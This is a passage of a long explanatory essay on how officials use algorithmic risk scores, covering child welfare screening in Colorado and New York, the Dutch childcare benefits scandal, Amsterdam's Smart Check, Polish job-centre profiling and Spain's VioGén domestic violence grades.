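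Scores changed few decisions in Douglas County, while a trial in another Colorado county found that they reduced harm. The most likely reason for the difference is when workers saw the score. Douglas County told its teams to form a view before opening the score, so by then they had a decision to defend. In the trial county, the team saw the score before its discussion and could use it to decide what to discuss. Neither study compared the two orders directly. Seeing the score late does have the advantage of keeping the score from influencing the team's own judgement. The Douglas County transcripts also date from the tool's early days and don't record what later happened to the children, so they could not show the kind of improvement the trial found.

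### Results from other counties

In a large county in the western United States, a technical limitation meant that teams could display scores at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to study the tool's effects in about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 (*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, 2026). They report that teams with scores investigated somewhat fewer low-risk children and sent more low-risk cases to an informal assessment, while decisions on high-risk children did not change. The effects faded over time, although teams consulted the tool more often. Workers may have learned to anticipate the scores, or looked at them out of habit.

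The tool in this county displayed colours as well as numbers. The researchers compared cases just above and just below each colour boundary, much as others did with Wisconsin's dropout labels. At most boundaries, the colour did not raise the investigation rate. At the boundary between orange and red, though, teams investigated red cases more often and chose the formal track more often.

The comparison between mornings and afternoons is weak. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, even though the average score was the same. But the two sessions received somewhat different reports, and unreliable timestamps prevented the researchers from checking whether the gap had existed before the launch, so they could not compare changes in the two sessions over time. They concede this in their limitations section, but their abstract still describes such a comparison.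 Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial, so both studies have ties to people who build such tools.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every high-scoring case unless the team writes down a reason not to. They point out that the scores predicted removals better than workers' decisions did. But developers had trained the tool to predict removals, whereas the workers were deciding whether a new allegation needed an investigation. *Better Together?* used hospital visits as its measure and found that such a rule would have added little once workers could see the scores, because the high-scoring children they chose not to investigate were at roughly average risk.

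A newer trial had a different result for high-risk children. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors had the score as well as the usual records, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. The fall is encouraging, but some of it may be due to the placements, since a child in foster care is no longer in the home that people were reporting.

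The broadest study, Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (2024), covers tools that agencies use after an investigation has begun. It compared more than a million investigations before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted such tools. The number of children for whom investigators confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1%. It fell among Black and Hispanic children and among those at relatively low risk, but rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce later findings of maltreatment, and their effects varied from county to county.

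Officials decide whether to confirm a finding of abuse, so a fall in confirmed findings could mean fewer mistaken findings or more missed abuse. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the scores themselves. With the most widely used tool, a predicted risk above 50% commonly led the caseworker to review the evidence in depth and a supervisor to read the file independently. Those two extra reviews might have changed the outcome for any family.

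In all of these studies, staff kept using their own judgement, but the findings differ on whether scores lead to more intervention for high-risk children. This may be because the officials were making different decisions. The Colorado teams had to apply a legal test to a new allegation, which the tool had not taken into account. A supervisor choosing which open cases to examine more closely has more freedom to start with the highest scores. In the agencies covered by the 121-county study, a high score could itself trigger a review. An agency should therefore look for evidence from the same kind of decision, not just from a similar tool.

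### Answers that staff change

The tools in these studies took their inputs from existing records, but some other tools rely on staff to enter the inputs by hand, knowing what the result will affect. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* draws on two years of fieldwork at an American child welfare agency, where the law required caseworkers to use such tools although they had no statistical training. Some changed the information they entered to obtain payments for foster care.

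A caseworker may have a decent motive for exaggerating a child's needs. Suppose foster parents cannot afford to keep a child, and a higher needs score would bring them more money. The caseworker describes occasional tantrums as severe behaviour problems, the payment rises and the child stays. A year later, a colleague unaware of the payment sees the high score and concludes that the child is too difficult for an ordinary foster home. If developers later train a model on these records, it will also learn from the exaggerated answer.

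An official who relies on such a score may therefore need to ask who entered the answers, when, and whether money or a service depended on the result. Allegheny's workers could get around a technical fault because the original files were still correct. An altered answer is harder to catch because the file may contain the same false statement. The official would have to ask the caseworker who entered it, or compare it with what the child's family and teachers say.

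Caseworkers can also face pressure to lower a score. If a high score means more visits and paperwork, a caseworker with too many cases has a reason to choose the milder answer. Counting how often staff follow the scores would not reveal either practice, because a caseworker can adjust her answers to get the score she wants and then follow it.

### Staff who have had no training

It is doubtful that the favourable results apply to untrained staff. The Colorado workers had practised with examples, and Douglas County required three hours of training. Neither study included a group that saw scores without training, so neither shows how much difference the training made.

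Workers did not need to be statisticians to understand what the score left out. Some in Douglas County admitted they had not read the training materials, and some did not know which records the tool used or what the scores meant. Even so, the workers often recognised that the score did not include the new allegation. At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors also remembered that the tool only summarised history. A worker who knows this has a reason to keep listening to the caller, whatever the score.

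Most of these workers also had advantages that training alone would not give a teacher or benefits clerk. They discussed each case with colleagues, had a new report of what was wrong and could look up the family's history. In the Colorado trial, larger teams seemed to do more to reduce some of the gaps between groups, though the county had not assigned team sizes at random. A Wisconsin counsellor looking at a list of red labels might have had no new report and no colleague to talk to.

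Without that support, an official could go wrong by ignoring the scores, as Davies believes caseworkers in Bristol did, or by deferring to them, as people sometimes do in laboratory tests of automation bias. The Douglas County workers who had skipped the training materials are the closest these studies come to untrained staff, but they usually had a colleague beside them who could explain what the scores meant.

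## Dutch benefits and New York child services: flags without reasons

Many of the Colorado workers knew roughly what a score summarised, but officials who handled childcare benefits in the Netherlands and child protection cases in New York City did not learn why a model had picked their cases for closer scrutiny.

### How the Dutch tax authority chose whom to check

The Dutch government refunds part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to as much as 96% for families on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a parent who makes a mistake on the application may have to repay a large sum. In 2013 the authority began using a "risk classification model" to catch mistakes before it paid. The director of its benefits department said the aim was to spare parents those repayments. But the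 department was also under political pressure over fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. The tax authority trained it on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. The model then scored each new application from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled the incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff for a manual check. The tax authority also described a slightly different rule, in which staff would in principle check every application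 scoring above 0.8 and then the next highest.

The model predicted errors, which are much more common than fraud. A parent who had misjudged her working hours and a gang that had invented a child would both have submitted incorrect applications, and an official could not tell from a high score which one she was dealing with.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the scorecard for May 2018, one answer (or a missing answer) was worth 8 points and the other was worth minus 1. The director said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk, but that an application needed several risk indicators to get a high score. These points show that the tax authority treated foreign citizenship as a warning sign in itself, although they do not show how many parents it checked because they were foreign. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depended on living in the Netherlands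 lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that.

The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government later argued that asking whether somebody is Dutch does not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports this defence and rejects it. The defence seems implausible, and the government had already accepted the regulator's conclusions, as the junior finance minister reminded parliament in a letter (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

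### What the reviewing official knew

The official who received a high-scoring application could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority told the regulator in writing that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case". The official could check the entries, call the parent, write to ask for documents or invite the parent to the office. She could also see the applicant's nationality in the benefits system.

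Suppose she opened an application from a Ghanaian mother whose childcare centre was 20 kilometres from home. If she had known that the distance had raised the score, she could have asked about it and perhaps learned that the centre was next to the mother's workplace. Without the reason, she had to check everything or guess what was wrong. An official who already suspected foreigners of cheating could see the mother's nationality on the screen and guess that it explained the score. Selective adherence could in this way add to a bias already in the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens documented what staff could see, but this doesn't show how often they made such guesses.

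The regulator found that selecting an application could delay the parent's advance payment, and that staff would usually ask for documents and pay the arrears once they had approved the application. Amnesty International goes further and describes suspension of payments as the immediate effect of selection. On either account, a family that relied on the benefit for most of its childcare bill could go without the money for a time because of a score that no official had yet examined or could explain.

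Outsiders could not get reliable answers either. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department conceded that the tax authority's statements had been incorrect or incomplete. A parent with a frozen payment had little chance of learning what the tax authority had not told the regulator.

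### The model and the recovery rules

Most of the harm that made the affair a national scandal happened after selection, under rules that had nothing to do with the score. The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future benefits because of a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, the tax authority added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments.

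These limits were very low. A single parent with two children and a full-time job on the minimum wage could receive more than €3,000 of childcare benefit in a month, so one disputed month could be enough to reach them. Because poorer parents received more benefit, they reached the limits sooner. Some families lost their homes because they could not pay the rent or mortgage. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was right.

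Officials also drew up lists of suspects by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it, though at most one in 40 of them had been part of the alert. The regulator found such searches discriminatory, separately from its finding on the model. Some civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Staff ran the searches by querying a database for a nationality and putting the results in a spreadsheet, so removing the citizenship indicator from the model would not have stopped them.

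In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the treatment of the parents was without precedent. The cabinet resigned the next month. It also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, but this figure is not limited to parents selected by the model. Amnesty International does not attribute all of the harm to the model.

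The model made some parents more likely than others to face those rules, partly on the basis of citizenship. A wrongly flagged parent would have lost some time and perhaps a few weeks' money under lenient rules, but under the rules in force the same flag could lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros over a missing signature. An official who knew why the model had selected an application might have closed more cases quickly, but could not have protected a parent who had forgotten to sign.

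### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing a model for its own welfare applications in 2019, hoping to avoid these mistakes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project to its end. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to send fewer people to investigators and to be right about a larger share of them.

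Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how each fact affects the score. Staff were to get training and written instructions on not trusting the result too much, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in a public register of government algorithms. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another would investigate it, and someone from a different department would decide.

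The city also tested for bias, which required choosing what to count. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
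| False alarm share | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the false alarm share. An official who looked only at flagged files would have found more mistakes among the Dutch ones and might have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted each group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations. (The figures imply that about half of the people in this test deserved an investigation. In practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the false alarm share would probably be much higher in daily use.)

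To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each old case counted in training. They gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had deserved an investigation, and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. In tests, the reweighting almost removed the gap in wrongful flags, but it made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already been more likely to flag wrongly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off, and that the city would struggle to detect such a bias.

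The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, had objected much earlier. It persuaded the city to drop age and some other facts from the scoring, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

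Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. It sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for flagging was too low because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising it would have reduced the flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

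Accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center describes a human review alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, which makes the finding about accuracy less certain.

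In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify such a biased algorithm. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Stopping was reasonable, but bias alone was a weak reason, because the city's tests had shown that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. The stronger reason was that the city investigated more people when it used the model, without finding a noticeably higher share of real problems. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers and promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

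Smart Check shows a limit to giving officials reasons. An employee who saw that a flag depended on an applicant's savings could check the savings, but no single file would have shown her that the model was wrongly flagging more women than men. The city discovered this by counting the results for whole groups. In May 2026, the news site NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

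### New York's hidden score

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) opens tens of thousands of child protection investigations a year. Senior specialists can give an extra review to only 200 or 300 cases a month, and since 2018 the agency has used a model to choose those cases. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes the model using an internal audit obtained through a public records request.

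The model estimates the chance that a child will suffer severe harm. It is built on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed, and uses 279 variables. Some concern the family's history with the agency, such as earlier injuries to the child and the number and length of calls about the child. Others include the mother's age, the number and ages of the child's siblings, the carers' physical and mental health, and the neighbourhood. The model does not use race, but according to the audit, location may partly stand in for it. This matters because people in the city report Black families to the agency at seven times the rate of White families.

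Severe harm is closer to what caseworkers want to prevent than removal from home, the outcome that Allegheny's tool predicts. But it is also very rare, and according to the audit, the model's predictions are "more likely to be incorrect than correct". The model still predicted past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier rules for choosing cases, such as picking children under one or carers who had misused drugs or alcohol. That is a fair reason to use it if the agency can review only a few hundred cases. The digital rights group EFF objects that it is unclear how many cases the developers used. Because the outcome is so rare, they may have had few cases for the model's 279 variables.

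A caseworker is already investigating the family when the model flags the case. A senior specialist reviews the file and may call an "action meeting", where the caseworker can be told to take steps she might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing more relatives, calling a teacher, making another home visit or consulting the agency's family court lawyers. ACS does not tell the caseworker, the family or the family's lawyer that the model flagged the case. Nila Natarajan, who helps run the family defence work at Brooklyn Defender Services, said that nothing in the evidence her office receives from ACS suggests that the agency uses such a tool.

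The agency briefly listed the model, along with a related one, in the city's annual reports on automated tools. According to the Social Science Research Council, ACS began using the related model in 2017 to assess families receiving preventive services. Yet several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of the severe-harm model from the reporters. A lawyer can learn from a public list that such a model exists, but not whether it affected her client.

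### The claim that the score only selects cases

ACS defends the model by pointing out that staff make every decision about a family. Its spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, acknowledged that no predictive tool is free of bias and said the agency audits whether the model performs similarly for different racial groups. She added that only a small fraction of cases end in removal. According to the news site Defector, which covered the subject after The Markup's investigation, the agency has also argued that the public does not need to oversee its algorithms because they only rank cases for staff to review.

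The defence is partly right. A flag in New York does not open an investigation, and a specialist who reads the file closely might notice that a caseworker has been unfair to the parents. But the review can lead to more home visits and more questions to a child's teacher, and parents cannot safely refuse these while the agency can ask a court to remove their child. Extra scrutiny can also turn up faults that the agency would overlook in another family. Even if staff judge every file fairly, flagged families face more of this than similar families the model does not flag.

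No one knows whether the reviews protect children. Kaufman said that ACS had not studied their effect on the outcome of cases and that an experiment was not feasible. The Colorado trial makes the claim about feasibility hard to accept as a general one. If ACS does not want to withhold a review from the families with the highest scores, it could randomly choose which cases close to the threshold to review, or compare cases on either side of it, as researchers did in Wisconsin. Severe harm is too rare for a small study to measure, but the agency could find out whether reviews uncover missed evidence, lead to services or make removal more likely.

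### The case for hiding a score

Keeping a flag from a caseworker has advantages. Most of New York's flags are wrong, and a caseworker who hears that a family is among those most likely to severely harm a child may start to see a bruised shin as evidence. She may also be as slow as the Douglas County teams to question a score that fits her view. If she does not know about the flag, her assessment gives the specialist a second opinion that the model has not influenced.

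Keeping the inputs secret also makes it harder for staff to tailor their answers, as some caseworkers did to obtain foster care payments. And a list of reasons can be persuasive without being informative. For example, "three earlier reports" sounds damning even if all three came from the same angry neighbour.

These advantages depend on the caseworker not knowing about the flag, and the New York arrangement only partly keeps it from her. She will notice when a senior specialist calls a meeting about her case, and may conclude that somebody considers the family dangerous. The Dutch official was in a worse position, because she knew that the system had selected the application but not why. In both places, staff could become suspicious without having the information they needed to test their suspicion.

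An agency that wants independent judgement could mix randomly chosen cases with the flagged ones and not tell the specialists reviewing them which are which. The specialists would then have to look for evidence in the file, because a case's selection for review would no longer be much of a sign of risk. The agency would also learn whether flagged cases contained more problems than ordinary ones. The extra reviews would burden some families picked only by chance, so the method suits paperwork reviews better than home visits.

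### What nobody can check

The main argument against hiding a score is that the people who know the family best cannot correct it. Jasmine Mitchell, who lives in Brooklyn, told The Markup that ACS had investigated her twice and found nothing either time. She blames an ex-boyfriend for the call that prompted the first investigation and a business partner for the second. The number of calls about a child counts towards the score, so two malicious calls could raise it. A caseworker who saw that the calls had raised the score could point out who had probably made them. As things stand, neither the caseworker nor Mitchell can know whether the score needs correcting.

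Karlena Hamblin's lawyer has no way of finding out whether the model has flagged her. Hamblin grew up in foster care and admitted herself to a psychiatric ward after developing symptoms of postpartum depression. Her first child went into foster care in 2017, and she is now raising a baby daughter under the agency's supervision. She still sees a therapist, and the agency's own documents note that she speaks up well for herself and her children and has support from relatives and friends. Her mental health and her past with the agency are the kinds of facts the model uses. If her lawyer knew of a flag, the lawyer might argue that the model gave too much weight to what happened in 2017.

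Hiding the reasons for a score also makes the agency's mistakes harder to detect and challenge. If Dutch officials had seen "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a high score, one of them might have objected years before the regulator did. Some of their colleagues were searching databases by nationality, so perhaps nobody would have. Even so, if officials had been shown the reasons, a parent, lawyer or journalist could have asked for them.

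The argument for hiding a score applies only to the caseworker, and only until she has made up her mind. After that, she could compare the flag with what she found. One safeguard is for her to record her own judgement before she sees the score. The argument also does not justify keeping the flag from a family's lawyer, whatever right to an explanation the law provides, because nobody expects the lawyer to be neutral. An agency might reasonably fear that a judge would treat a high score as evidence of abuse, but it could address this by telling the court how often such flags are wrong.

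Secrecy is hardest to defend where the flag itself harms the person. A specialist can read a New York family's file without disturbing the family, and might withhold the reason for choosing it until she needs something from them. When the Dutch tax authority withheld a payment, the parent was already short of money. She needed to know that day what to send in, but the official on the telephone could not tell her why she had been flagged.

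## Poland and Spain: officials who rarely changed the computer's category

Job centre clerks in Poland and police officers in Spain typed in the answers that produced the category on their screen, so they knew more about it than the Dutch officials, who could not see why a model had selected an application. The clerks and officers could also change the category, but they seldom did. In Poland the category determined what help an unemployed person could get, and in Spain how closely the police would protect a woman who had reported her partner for violence.

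### Three profiles at the Polish job centre

From 2014, Polish job centres interviewed every unemployed person using a computer-based questionnaire. According to Niklas, a legal scholar who studied the system, the questionnaire combined details from the person's registration with answers from the interview. The clerk chose one of the listed answers to each question. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and the result determined which of three profiles the person was given, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights.

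Profile I was for people who needed little more than information about vacancies. Profile II gave access to most of a job centre's services, such as training, work placements and subsidised jobs. Profile III was for people whom the tool rated furthest from work, and it offered a much narrower choice, mainly special programmes. About two thirds of people were in Profile II and most of the rest were in Profile III.

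*Poland*, an article by the Berlin-based research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, and that this reduced their chances of getting assistance. Suppose a single mother wants to train as a bookkeeper and lives in a village 30 kilometres from the nearest employer. Her answers put her in profile III because she has been out of work for years and has no childcare. Although this category marks her as needing the most help, she can't take the course she wants because it is for people in profile II.

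The clerk could move the mother to profile II if she thought the computer had got it wrong. Across Poland, clerks changed fewer than one result in 100. They reportedly had no time to think about the details, feared having to justify a change to their superiors, and believed the process was objective.

The government had encouraged that belief. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of how the system came about, explains that policymakers presented the tool's numbers as "objective" and the clerks' assessments as "subjective". They did so because critics had called the earlier way of allocating help arbitrary and said that job centres favoured people who were easy to place. A clerk who changed a profile was therefore doing what the reform was supposed to stop. But an unemployed person who disagreed with a profile had no right of appeal, so the clerk's power to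 change it was their main protection.

### Clerks who distrusted the tool and left its results alone

Polish clerks rarely overrode the computer, but not because they were satisfied with it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. These were the views of offices rather than individual clerks, but it is hard to believe that nearly all the clerks in those offices thought the computer was right more than 99% of the time.

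There were also good grounds for doubting the results. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the tool failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable. The designers had misapplied a statistical model from psychology and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. A clerk could not have found these faults by reading one person's answers, though she could have noticed that a particular profile made no sense.

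The sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska has studied why clerks did not step in more often. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' seminar announcement *Human in the loop*, her research shows that frontline staff rely too much on the algorithm. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research attributed such reliance to the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which people work. Her study of the Polish system identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on clerks' oversight. This fits the reported reasons better than a purely psychological explanation, because training clerks to think more critically about computers would not have given them more time for each interview.

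Profiling ended after a legal challenge that had little to do with the clerks. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the formal ground that the government had decided which data the tool could use, when parliament should have set this out in an act. The Tribunal agreed in June 2018, and the government abolished profiling in 2019. The government could have kept the tool by asking parliament to put the list of data into law, but the job centres' verdict on the tool gave it little reason to.

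### The Spanish police questionnaire

VioGén is a computer system that Spain's Interior Ministry introduced in 2007 to help police protect women from violent partners and former partners. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) gives the fullest account of how officers used it.

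After interviewing the woman and looking at other evidence, an officer answered 35 questions, mostly with yes or no. The officer had to say, for example, whether threats or aggression had escalated in the past six months, whether the man had an addiction, and whether the woman had told him she wanted to leave. Some answers, such as those indicating that the man was jealous or suicidal, counted for more than others. VioGén then graded the risk of another attack as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

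A woman with a low grade could expect little more than follow-up calls. At higher grades, police patrolled near her home and monitored the man's movements. At the extreme grade, they could guard her around the clock. Officers had to reassess the risk within 90 days of an attack.

Police could raise the computed grade if the evidence justified it, and their training covered this. Officials told The New York Times that officers nevertheless accepted the grade about 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) had reported the same figure from an audit by the firm Eticas, but noted that the audit relied on limited data.

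The police had too few staff to give everyone close protection. The military police in the province of Seville receive about 20 new cases a day, and in some places one officer has more than 100 women to look after. VioGén's risk grade helps the officer decide whom to call first. Before VioGén, that decision depended on the officer's experience, which could be limited. The commander in charge of such cases for the military police in Seville called the system effective but not perfect.

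### Women with low grades

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat near Madrid. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death.

A police report noted that Hemid was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours had heard her screams but said that the police never interviewed them. Staff at her children's school had noticed signs of trouble, and nobody asked them either. The police have not released the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which answers were wrong or missing. But a short interview with an exhausted woman is more likely to miss dangers than to record false ones. The score rises only if someone reports danger, so a low score can mean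 just that the woman kept quiet.

Luz, who lives in a village in southern Spain, received low risk grades after several attacks because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything. She knew some of the officers. After a lawyer who specialised in such cases helped her, her grade rose to extreme and the police guarded her day and night, though her partner may have changed little in the meantime.

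In other cases, police did know of something alarming. According to a police report, Eva Jaular's former boyfriend had stuck a knife into a sofa cushion beside her and remarked on how well it went in. Her risk grade was low. Six weeks after the incident, he killed her and their baby daughter. An officer can treat such a threat as a reason to raise a grade without a statistical argument.

A low grade can also influence people who had no part in the interview. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible grade and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her family later won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly. Hemid obtained a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer told him that the police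 would do nothing because of her low grade.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a case in which a mother asked a judge to stop her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had estimated a low risk. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls. VioGén grades the danger of another attack on the woman, so a low rating was weak evidence that the children would be safe with their father.

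### What the deaths show about the grades

By 2024 men had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The Interior Ministry would not disclose those women's risk grades, so The New York Times used reports from a judicial agency that gave the grades of 98 women who were later killed. Fifty-five of the 98 had a grade of negligible or low.

The ministry objected that these figures were misleading because some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. It also said that homicide was too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. According to the government, repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15% over the same period, although other changes in law and policing could have contributed.

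The ministry is right that 55 deaths out of 98 do not show that the grades were worthless. About 83% of women with active cases had negligible or low grades, so more than half of the deaths would probably be in that group even if the tool worked fairly well. Similarly, in Wisconsin more than a third of the pupils who did not graduate on time had green labels. If the share of low grades was similar in earlier years, roughly one in 5,000 women graded negligible or low was killed, compared with one in 1,300 of the others. The grades therefore carried some information about lethal danger, and perhaps more than these rates suggest, since police protection may have saved some women with higher grades.

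But an officer deciding whether to offer protection is also trying to prevent violence that doesn't kill. According to the ministry's own figures, 8% of women with a negligible grade and 14% of those with a low grade reported further harm. Few people would call a one-in-seven chance that a man will attack his partner again "low", and the true share is probably higher, because a woman who got little help from the police the first time may not go back. The main danger of a low score is false reassurance, because the word sounds safe to the official but means only that other women had higher scores.

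Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 35% of the women the auditors interviewed had learned their grade, so most had no chance to say that it was too low. The auditors also argue that the system gives too little weight to psychological violence and newer forms of abuse without physical contact. They found that, among women who were killed, those without children had systematically received lower scores. They put the share of women graded medium or above at 3%, compared with 17% of active cases in the government's figures. The police may close low-grade cases sooner, which would explain part of the gap.

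Eticas (2024) says it offered the ministry an internal audit that never took place, and that in 2021 it began an external one with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation that works with survivors. Interviews and court data can show how women experienced the system and what happened in the worst cases, but they cannot give reliable error rates for hundreds of thousands of assessments. Only the ministry has the data to calculate those rates.

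### The 2025 version

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a new version of the system, VioGén 2. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) called it a major overhaul, but the ministry described it as a scheduled update, according to the local news site Spain in English (2025). VioGén 2 has no "negligible" risk grade, so every woman it assesses is graded at least "low".

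This removes the most misleading word. Telling a woman with a black eye that her risk is negligible was indefensible when one in 12 women with that grade reported further harm. Some victims' organisations would go further. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), they consider any low grade nonsensical because going to the police can itself provoke the abuser. But if every woman had a high grade, the grades would not help officers with 100 cases each choose whom to protect first.

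The change also does nothing for women in the middle of the scale, such as the woman described in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. ABC News has since reported that 274 women in the system have been killed, but that total goes back to the system's early years, so it cannot show whether the new version is better. There appears to be no public, independent measure of how often VioGén 2 grades women too low. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told the broadcaster that all the institutions involved need to improve, because a woman's risk changes over time. That is a good reason not to rely on a grade from last month.

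### Permission to act above the score

The cases from schools and benefits offices mostly concerned people whom a tool had wrongly flagged. In Spain the more dangerous mistake is to leave a woman unprotected, so VioGén's rules let officers raise a grade. Officers may still be reluctant to do so. If an officer raises a grade and nothing happens, a colleague may ask why a patrol car spent a month outside the woman's flat, whereas an officer who keeps the computed grade can point to the computer if the man attacks. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar efforts, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation.

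Caution was the easier course in Allegheny County, where closing a flagged case required a supervisor's agreement. Being cautious takes more effort in Spain, because raising a grade commits officers and money that a busy station may not have. Police unions complain of overwork, so this is a likely reason officers rarely override grades, although nobody seems to have asked a large number of them why they didn't change a grade.

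An officer needs to know that her superiors will support her if she raises a grade on specific evidence and no attack follows. Officers cannot raise every grade, because more than 75,000 women had negligible or low grades in 2024 and the police could not have patrolled all their streets. But the knife in the cushion, or an interview that a frightened woman cut short, would justify more protection, or at least another conversation before the police act on the grade.

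### What a low override rate can mean

A 95% acceptance rate does not prove automation bias, because the officers might have chosen the same grades without the tool. Suppose an officer keeps 95 of 100 computed grades. If she would have chosen 94 of those 95 grades on her own, the tool changed one decision. If she would have chosen only 70 of them, it changed 25. To find out how many decisions the tool changed, somebody would have to record what she thought before she saw the computed grade, as the Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo recommends.

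Even if the tool changed 25 decisions, it might have improved them. An inexperienced officer who defers to a good tool may be acting sensibly. Proof of automation bias requires cases in which an officer accepted a grade she had good reason to doubt. Jaular's case looks like one, and Hemid's may be another, but a few terrible cases cannot show how common the problem was among hundreds of thousands of assessments.

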